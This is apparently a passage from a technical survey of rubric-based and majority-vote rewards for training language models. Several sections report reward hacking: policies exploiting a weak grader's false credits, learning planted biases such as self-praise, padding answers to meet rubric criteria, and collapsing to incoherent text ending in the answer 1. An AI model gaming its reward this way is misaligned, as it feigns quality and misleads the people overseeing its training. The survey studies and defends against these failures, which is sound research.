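Researchers first used rubrics for testing. HealthBench, for example, is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made rubrics the reward in reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o used each answer to write a rubric with seven or eight criteria on average. During training, a grader (a judge that marks criteria) checked every rollout. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met:

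$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Faults are phrased as things to avoid, so a response with no misinformation earns the weight of "avoids misinformation".

One of these rubrics concerns a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. Its most heavily weighted criteria require the correct formula for the sodium bicarbonate dose and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. A criterion with less weight requires an explanation of why he should not get the full calculated dose of 780 milliequivalents at once.

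A single grading error can greatly change the reward. The table shows an invented rubric for grading a response to a parent who asks how to treat a four-year-old's fever. The response mentions a stiff neck but not difficulty waking.

| Invented criterion | Weight | Correct mark | Mark with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight | 3 | Met | Met |
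| Names both a stiff neck and difficulty waking as reasons to get urgent help | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 1 | Met | Met |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **1.0** |

A response that includes both danger signs but omits the fluids gets 0.9, so the error gives the less safe response the higher score. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail to mention difficulty waking, and the grader makes this mistake on only one of them. GRPO then gives that rollout an advantage of about 2.65. With correct grading, every advantage would have been 0, so the whole update comes from the mistake.

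Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. It scored 23.9% when the reward was a judge's mark out of ten, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. With rubrics written by a model, the policy scored 32.0% if that model had no reference answers and 35.9% if it did, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. In the rubric runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked somewhat better than the formula.

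In a separate test, the score was 37.2% with or without the criteria about faults. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble foreseeing which mistakes a policy will make. A weakness of their main comparison is that GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's errors would have scored well.

### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

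*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the reward remains when the grading is better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The training sets had about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

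On responses from the untrained policy, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Its errors usually gave too much credit, and a policy can learn to exploit errors of that kind. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

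$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i(t) J_i(t)}{\sum_i w_i N_i(t)}$$

The sum runs over all criteria of all test prompts. $N_i(t)$ is 1 if criterion $i$ is newly credited at check $t$, and $J_i(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the new credits have a total weight of 100 and the whole panel rejects credits with a total weight of 40, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise under the weak grader in medicine, so using a more capable policy did not prevent it.

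The rate can rise without the policy getting worse, because errors make up more of the new credits once real improvements run out. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. The policy therefore kept most of its real gain while the weak grader's reward continued to rise.

HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. When the policy was trained with the weak grader, its score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, but the scores they list imply about 19%. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450.

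The panel may be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak grader 76.3. By this measure the panel is hardly better than the strong grader, so some of the "exploitation" under the strong grader may be ordinary disagreement between two equally good graders. The rise under the weak grader is harder to explain this way.

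GPT-5.4 then described why the grader had gone wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted only some of them, as in the fever example.
- In 34.6%, the grader treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out.
- In 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim.

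The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Both models were already instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so firmer instructions may not help much. Splitting criteria into separate parts looks more promising, because 32.9% of all the errors came from accepting a two-part requirement when only half of it was met.

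### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Even perfect grading rewards only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the final policy from the medical run that used the strong grader. The three frontier judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

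The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column shows the change when they rated answers to HealthBench questions instead.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
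| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. An extra sentence can meet another criterion of this kind, but it can't undo one already met. In the fever example, a page listing every known danger sign would meet the criterion with the most weight, and the rubric wouldn't penalise its length.

In the medical rubrics, criteria that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that rewarded the absence of errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4% of those the rubrics asked for, but the judges did not rate the answers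 as safer.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

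The judges' instructions probably exaggerated the reversal. The judges were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which closely matches the trained policy's weakness. On HealthBench questions, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the same judges preferred the original in only 57% of the cases with a clear winner. No doctors compared the answers, but all three judges found the trained policy less accurate.

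A stronger grader reduced this problem but did not solve it. Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

HealthBench scores also come from rubrics, so they would not have revealed it. Under the strong grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose by almost half, while judges without a rubric came to prefer the original model's answers to the same questions. A rise in HealthBench score after rubric training, including the one Gunjal and colleagues found, is therefore weaker evidence of better advice than it seems.

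### The self-internalisation gap

Running three frontier judges at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues use the policy's own probabilities to compute a cheaper warning signal, which they call the self-internalisation gap.

They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions. For every response $o$, they then compared how probable the policy found it with and without the rubric in view:

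$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right], \qquad o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|o|$ keeps long responses from dominating. The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these responses a higher probability when its prompt includes the rubric used to generate them. The gap moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

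The answers a policy writes when it can see the rubric make a good target. Before any training, the policy earned 0.75 from the panel in medicine when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak grader never raised the lower score above 0.38. The gap between the two scores should shrink as long as the policy is learning what the rubric requires, and stop shrinking if it only learns to fool the grader.

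Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward from the weak grader peaked at or near the end of the run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping by the gap gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping by the training reward.

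The signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because its target is an answer that follows the rubric. The gap kept closing until the end of training under the strong grader, even though judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planted biases

In ordinary training, a grader has many biases, and nobody knows when the policy learns to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces one bias at a time. Its system, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words, phrases of blessing or a particular layout. The researchers recorded the bonus and the rubric score separately, so they could see when the bonus began to rise without the rubric score.

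Self-praise is a realistic choice because policies in an earlier experiment with rubric rewards learned to describe their own advice as highly relevant, and the grader often accepted these descriptions.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, but started at very different times. The table compares the step at which exploitation began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that good responses had the feature more often than poor ones, and a ratio below 1 means they had it less often.

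| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that often accompanies good answers is rewarded with them, so the policy learns it early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the policy took hundreds of steps longer to learn it. A short trial run could therefore miss it, and the runs in the two settings without exploitation may also have been too short to reveal any.

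Self-praise was no less harmful for being discovered late. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On instruction following, self-praise also lowered the benchmark score. However, the policy trained with it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, while the unbiased policy scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge gave higher scores for the same habits.

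They also built an agent that reads training logs and compares early responses with late ones, without access to the separate scores. It detected all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed three. But a bonus of 0.5 is large and each run had only one planted bias, so a real grader's smaller, overlapping biases would probably be harder to detect.

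### Dropping criteria at random

An error in the reward is easiest for a policy to exploit when it is present at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomly removed a fraction $f$ of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each step. It scored all rollouts in a group with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remained comparable. For example, a response that opens with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" gains no reward for the summary on steps that omit this criterion.

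It is not obvious that this should work, because on average every criterion loses the same fraction of its influence. If each one stays with probability $1-f$, a response's expected lead over its group shrinks by that factor, and GRPO rescales the rewards anyway. What changes is the noise. Before the rescaling, the variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f) \sum_j w_j^2 \delta_j^2$$

where $\delta_j$ is the response's mark on criterion $j$ minus the group's average mark. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 and a response leads by 4 weighted points. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the variance is 4, but if it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the variance is only 1. Dropout therefore gives a noisier signal to responses that depend on a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

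They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference evaluator. The table gives the reference evaluator's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard part of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
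| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. In both subjects, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have produced a better policy than training with dropout for 600 steps. Dropout is therefore most useful when it isn't practical to check where the peak is.

The gains in medicine may also be due to chance. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, dropout scored 26.2 against 23.2 for the full rubric, but a second dropout run with the same settings scored only 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, although it comes from only one run per setting. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes a good answer.

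Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points at every model size in both subjects, but the result for the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine depends on which of the two ordinary dropout runs it is compared with.

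### Changing the rubric

Dropout can't add a criterion missing from the rubric. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in existing criteria from behaviour that no criterion covers, and proposes updating rubrics during training to address both. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had already tried such updates in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, starting from rubrics written by human annotators.

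Their example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two responses both mention it, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric gives them equal scores. To catch such differences, the method does the following at each step:

1. The current policy and an earlier one each write eight responses to a prompt.
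2. A language model compares them in pairs and turns differences that the rubric misses into new weighted criteria.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the current rollouts on the old and new criteria together.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from missing criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of all relevant criteria, the error in the policy's update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor for how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding missing criteria lowers this bound, but the proof does not show that a language model will find them.

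With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method improved on fixed human rubrics by up to 8% across several benchmarks. The new criteria often concerned transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning. Adding text is the easiest way to show many of these qualities, so these updates may not remove the incentive to write long answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer together with the policy, so that the criteria keep distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

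*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad response that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" checks only for the name, a response that names Paris but places it in Asia passes. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric, and the revision counts only if the bad response now scores lower. This continues for up to seven rounds.

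The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Training with them also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons. Each criterion has to test a single requirement, which should reduce the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found on compound criteria. The attacks also provide concrete faults to penalise, which Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writers had to guess. But a fault that the attacking model does not produce will still go unpenalised.

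### A critic that has to be right

Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (*RLAC*; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a response against one requirement instead of a list of criteria. A critic names the requirement that the policy's response most likely fails, and an external validator checks it. The critic earns a reward if the response fails, and the policy earns one if it passes.

One check can stand in for many because a response is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test:

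$$\mathbf{1}[\text{all requirements met}] = \min_{c} R(x, y, c)$$

where $R(x, y, c)$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 otherwise. A perfect critic would always name a requirement that the response fails, if there is one. A real critic only approximates this, so Wu and colleagues train it alongside the policy.

For short biographies, the validator compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter policy. Checking every fact gave 86.7% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Using a preference model as the reward gave only 72.3%.

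Both the validator and the critic's training mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter policy ended at 60.7%, slightly below its starting point of 61.9%. With a critic that did not learn, the policy reached 82.5%, marginally above the 81.7% with a trained critic, but it did so by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, against 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

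A rubric that lists things to include rewards extra claims even if some are false. Searching a response for one false claim has the opposite problem, because every extra claim becomes a risk. Medical advice needs to be both complete and accurate, so a reward for it would probably have to combine the two.

RLAC also needs something reliable to check against. A validator could look up a drug's maximum dose, but it could not look up whether an answer gave a worried parent the right amount of detail.

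## Majority vote as a reward in mathematics

RLAC used Wikipedia to check disputed facts. A majority vote needs no outside source, because the policy's own most frequent answer counts as correct. On one set of mathematics problems, training with this reward worked almost as well as training on the gold answers.

### Voting when the model answers

Voting began as a way to get better answers from a model without training it. The usual method was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives a single answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 responses with written reasoning, read the final answer $a_i$ from each, and chose the answer with the most votes:

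$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

This method, called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that response was no better, at 74.1%, because the model gave right and wrong responses similar probabilities.

Wang and colleagues suggest that voting works because a problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Voting helps little when a model can hardly do the task. When asked to join the last letters of four words, Google's LaMDA was right 8.2% of the time with or without voting. On questions about coin flips, where guessing gives 50%, voting raised another model's accuracy from 50.4% to 50.5%.

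### Training on voted answers

Sampling forty solutions takes forty times as much compute as sampling one. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) therefore trained PaLM-540B to give the answer that voting would choose in a single attempt. They had the model write 32 solutions to each training question, then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the solutions that reached the most frequent answer. On GSM8K's test problems, the accuracy of single answers rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly what the original model had reached by voting. Voting with the trained model reached 82.1%.

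Nobody had checked the majority answers, and some were wrong. But Huang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct. Wrong majority answers usually had fewer votes than correct ones, so fewer bad solutions went into the training data.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also used the answers that lost. Their method, ScPO, samples eight responses and pairs one that has the most common answer with one that has the least common. It trains on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives each pair the weight

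$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

where $V$ is the number of votes for a response's answer and $k$ is the number of responses. A pair with six votes against one out of eight has a weight of 0.625, while three against two has only 0.125. In the first round on mathematics, ScPO also skipped problems on which no answer got at least half the votes.

The table shows the accuracy of single answers from Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, after two rounds of each kind of training. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems.

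| Source of the training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Pairs chosen by a preference model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning on voted solutions | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| ScPO | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs chosen by gold answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

ScPO came within a point of the accuracy reached by training on gold answers, but it also trained on thousands of model-written problems that the gold runs did not use. It needed them because only around a quarter of the MATH problems had a clear majority answer. Requiring 70% of the votes instead of half made the preference pairs more accurate but left fewer than 700 of them, and the model's accuracy after one round was 14.8% instead of 17.4%.

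Between the first and second rounds of ScPO on GSM8K, the accuracy of single answers rose from 61.0% to 63.9%, while the accuracy of an eight-way vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. By the second round, ScPO was mostly training the model to give its majority answer more often.

### The TTRL algorithm

ScPO collects its votes once per round. Test-time reinforcement learning, from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, takes a new vote at every training step:

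1. The policy writes 64 responses to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The trainer keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy, which then casts the votes in the next step.

Apart from the extra responses for the vote, this is ordinary training with a different label, so a developer can implement it by changing the reward function.

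Suppose eight rollouts in a group answer 12, 12, 12, 15, 7, 9, 3 and 20, and the correct answer is 15. The pseudo-label is 12, the most common answer, so the three rollouts that answered 12 get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. These rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each 12 therefore gets an advantage of $0.625/0.484 \approx 1.29$, and every other answer, including the correct 15, gets $-0.375/0.484 \approx -0.77$.

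| Answer | Rollouts | Vote reward | Gold reward | Vote advantage | Gold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 15 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +2.65 |
| 7, 9, 3 and 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The pseudo-label is wrong, but four of the eight rewards are the same as with the gold answer, because 7, 9, 3 and 20 match neither 12 nor 15. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, only rollouts that gave the pseudo-label or the correct answer get wrong rewards. If their shares of the group are $m$ and $c$, the share of correct rewards is $1 - m - c$, which here is $1 - 3/8 - 1/8 = 1/2$. The more a policy's mistakes scatter, the smaller $m$ is and the more rewards are correct.

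Zuo and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on AIME 2024, the school competition that DeepSeek-AI used. Although only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct. The most frequent answer accounted for 16.6% of the responses.

The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because about 13% of this model's answers were right before training. A reward of 0 for every rollout would have been correct about 87% of the time and given the policy nothing to learn from. In the worked example, all four correct rewards go to wrong answers. The update lowers the probability of the one correct rollout and raises the probability of the wrong answer 12, so it makes the policy worse on this problem. Zuo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tolerates some errors in the reward, while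 *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the gains to errors on different problems cancelling out.

### Results on mathematics and science

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. AMC is another American school competition, MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices. The table gives average accuracy before and after training, in percent.

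| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

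Models already trained extensively in reasoning also improved. With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B went from 72.5% to 82.5% on AIME 2024. The Llama results are useful because Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues note.

TTRL also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Single answers from the trained policy were 83.4% accurate, well above the original model's vote, so TTRL did more than teach the policy to repeat its first majority answers. Zuo and colleagues also trained the same model on the gold answers to these 500 problems, and its accuracy followed almost the same curve as with TTRL.

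Some of this improvement seems to come from better presentation rather than better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. The untrained model scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%). Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. The untrained model probably failed easy problems because it rambled or never stated a final answer.

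Models that already present their answers properly have less to gain in this way. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used TTRL to raise the MATH-500 accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 77.6%. Zuo and colleagues had raised the base model's accuracy from 60.5% to 80.5%.

Another part of the gain comes from the model more reliably giving answers it could already produce. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 both before and after training, although the average accuracy of its sampled answers doubled. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that most of TTRL's gains are of this type, and that more problems go from right to wrong than the model truly learns to solve.

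AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B still looks reliable, because its greedy accuracy rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% in three runs.

### Training on the test problems

TTRL trains on the problems in the benchmark itself. This would normally be cheating, but the policy can only attempt the problems repeatedly before it is evaluated, and never sees the answers. ScPO had already trained on test problems in this way, using logic puzzles that had no public solutions, and raised accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%.

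*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spending more computation on an answer from changing the model with test data. Self-consistency only spends more computation, while TTRL also changes the model, using the extra samples to supply the training labels.

A TTRL score therefore measures how well a model does on particular problems after long practice on them, and isn't comparable with an ordinary benchmark score. Zuo and colleagues list their models beside others trained on thousands of labelled problems, but acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair. The practice also takes a lot of compute. They made 80 passes over AIME 2024 with 64 responses per problem, which is 5,120 attempts at each one.

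The policy learns something that carries over to other problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others, accuracy rose substantially on all of them. The runs on separate difficulty levels also suggest this. The best of those five policies reached 76.3% on its own level, and the one for the hardest level, which has 134 of the 500 problems, reached 39.2%. The five policies can't have averaged more than about 66% across all 500 problems, but a single policy trained on all of them reached 73.0%. Practice on some problems may have helped with others, though the single policy may also have trained for more steps.

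Bai and colleagues worry that a policy trained on a small, fixed set of problems will learn their wording instead of their logic. In their method, the policy also rephrases each problem and trains on the new versions. Qwen3-4B reached 90.3% accuracy on MATH-500 with this method and 85.0% with TTRL. The difference is weak evidence that TTRL overfits to wording, because the rephrased problems also gave the policy more training.

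### Where TTRL fails

Zuo and colleagues report two causes of failure, one of which is poor settings. Two runs on AIME 2024 failed because of the batch size or the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, and the policy's outputs stayed scattered throughout both runs. Small, hard sets of problems also needed more passes than large ones.

The other is a lack of prior knowledge. In the runs on separate difficulty levels, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest. Training came closer to failing on GPQA. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 24.9%, no better than guessing among four choices, and gained about one point, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B started slightly higher and got worse.

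### Two conditions for a useful vote

Majority voting first requires a program that can detect when two answers are the same. Strict matching splits the vote for a correct answer, just as it can reject a correct answer when there is a gold answer. Long answers are harder to vote on, even when only one is correct. In the ScPO experiment, the answer to each logic puzzle was a whole table, and two responses seldom agreed on every cell. Prasad and colleagues had to double the number of samples and accept any answer with two votes. If all eight rollouts in a group give different answers, each answer has one vote, and the choice of pseudo-label is arbitrary.

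The second condition is that the policy gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer, even if it is right less than half the time. Suppose a policy is right on 20% of its attempts and divides the rest equally among ten wrong answers, at 8% each. In a vote of 64, the correct answer gets about 13 votes on average and each wrong one about 5, so the vote will usually be right. A policy that is right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time is twice as accurate, but its vote will usually be wrong, and more samples make the wrong result more likely.

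The second condition often fails on hard problems. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority can reflect a systematic error, and that a vote discards all information about the answers that came second or third. A correct answer that loses by 31 votes to 33 gets the same reward of 0 as a random guess.

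A trainer can check the first condition by reading a few answers, but checking the second requires the gold answers that voting was meant to replace. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal framework for when these labels are reliable. The best available sign that a majority answer is correct is the size of the majority, which tracked correctness well in PaLM-540B, a model not trained on majority votes. It becomes less informative during such training, which also enlarges wrong majorities and can end in collapse.

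## How training on majority votes collapses

A majority vote rewards agreement among a policy's answers, and the policy can learn to answer more consistently without getting better at mathematics. The TTRL runs described so far trained on at most 500 problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward on much larger training sets and tested the policy on competition problems that were not in those sets.

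They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. On the 12,000 training problems of MATH and on 919 older AIME problems, training on majority votes worked as well as training on gold answers, within statistical error, and peak accuracy was about twice that of the untrained model. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy with majority votes rose as fast as with gold answers for 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with gold answers kept improving. The majority-vote run peaked at about three quarters of the accuracy that the gold-answer run eventually reached.

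The fall coincided with a sudden rise in the vote reward and the KL divergence. After 1,200 steps, the policy responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. This made every vote unanimous, so every rollout received the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy maximizes the reward and may be easier to learn than mathematics when the problems are hard. Their KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse.

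Accuracy began to fall before the policy had gone through the problem set once, since 600 steps at 16 problems per step cover fewer than 10,000 problems. Something the policy learned from the votes on some problems must have carried over to the rest, because the fall can't have come just from reinforcing its earlier answers to repeated problems.

### The sharpening argument

He and colleagues explain the loss of variety with an argument about a single problem. Let $p_k$ be the total probability that the policy $\pi_k$ gives to responses ending in the majority answer. Suppose the trainer fixes the result of the vote and finds the policy with the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_k$. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1:

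$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_k(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

Since only majority responses earn the reward of 1, the odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor at every full update:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1 - p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p_k}{1 - p_k}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72, and a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

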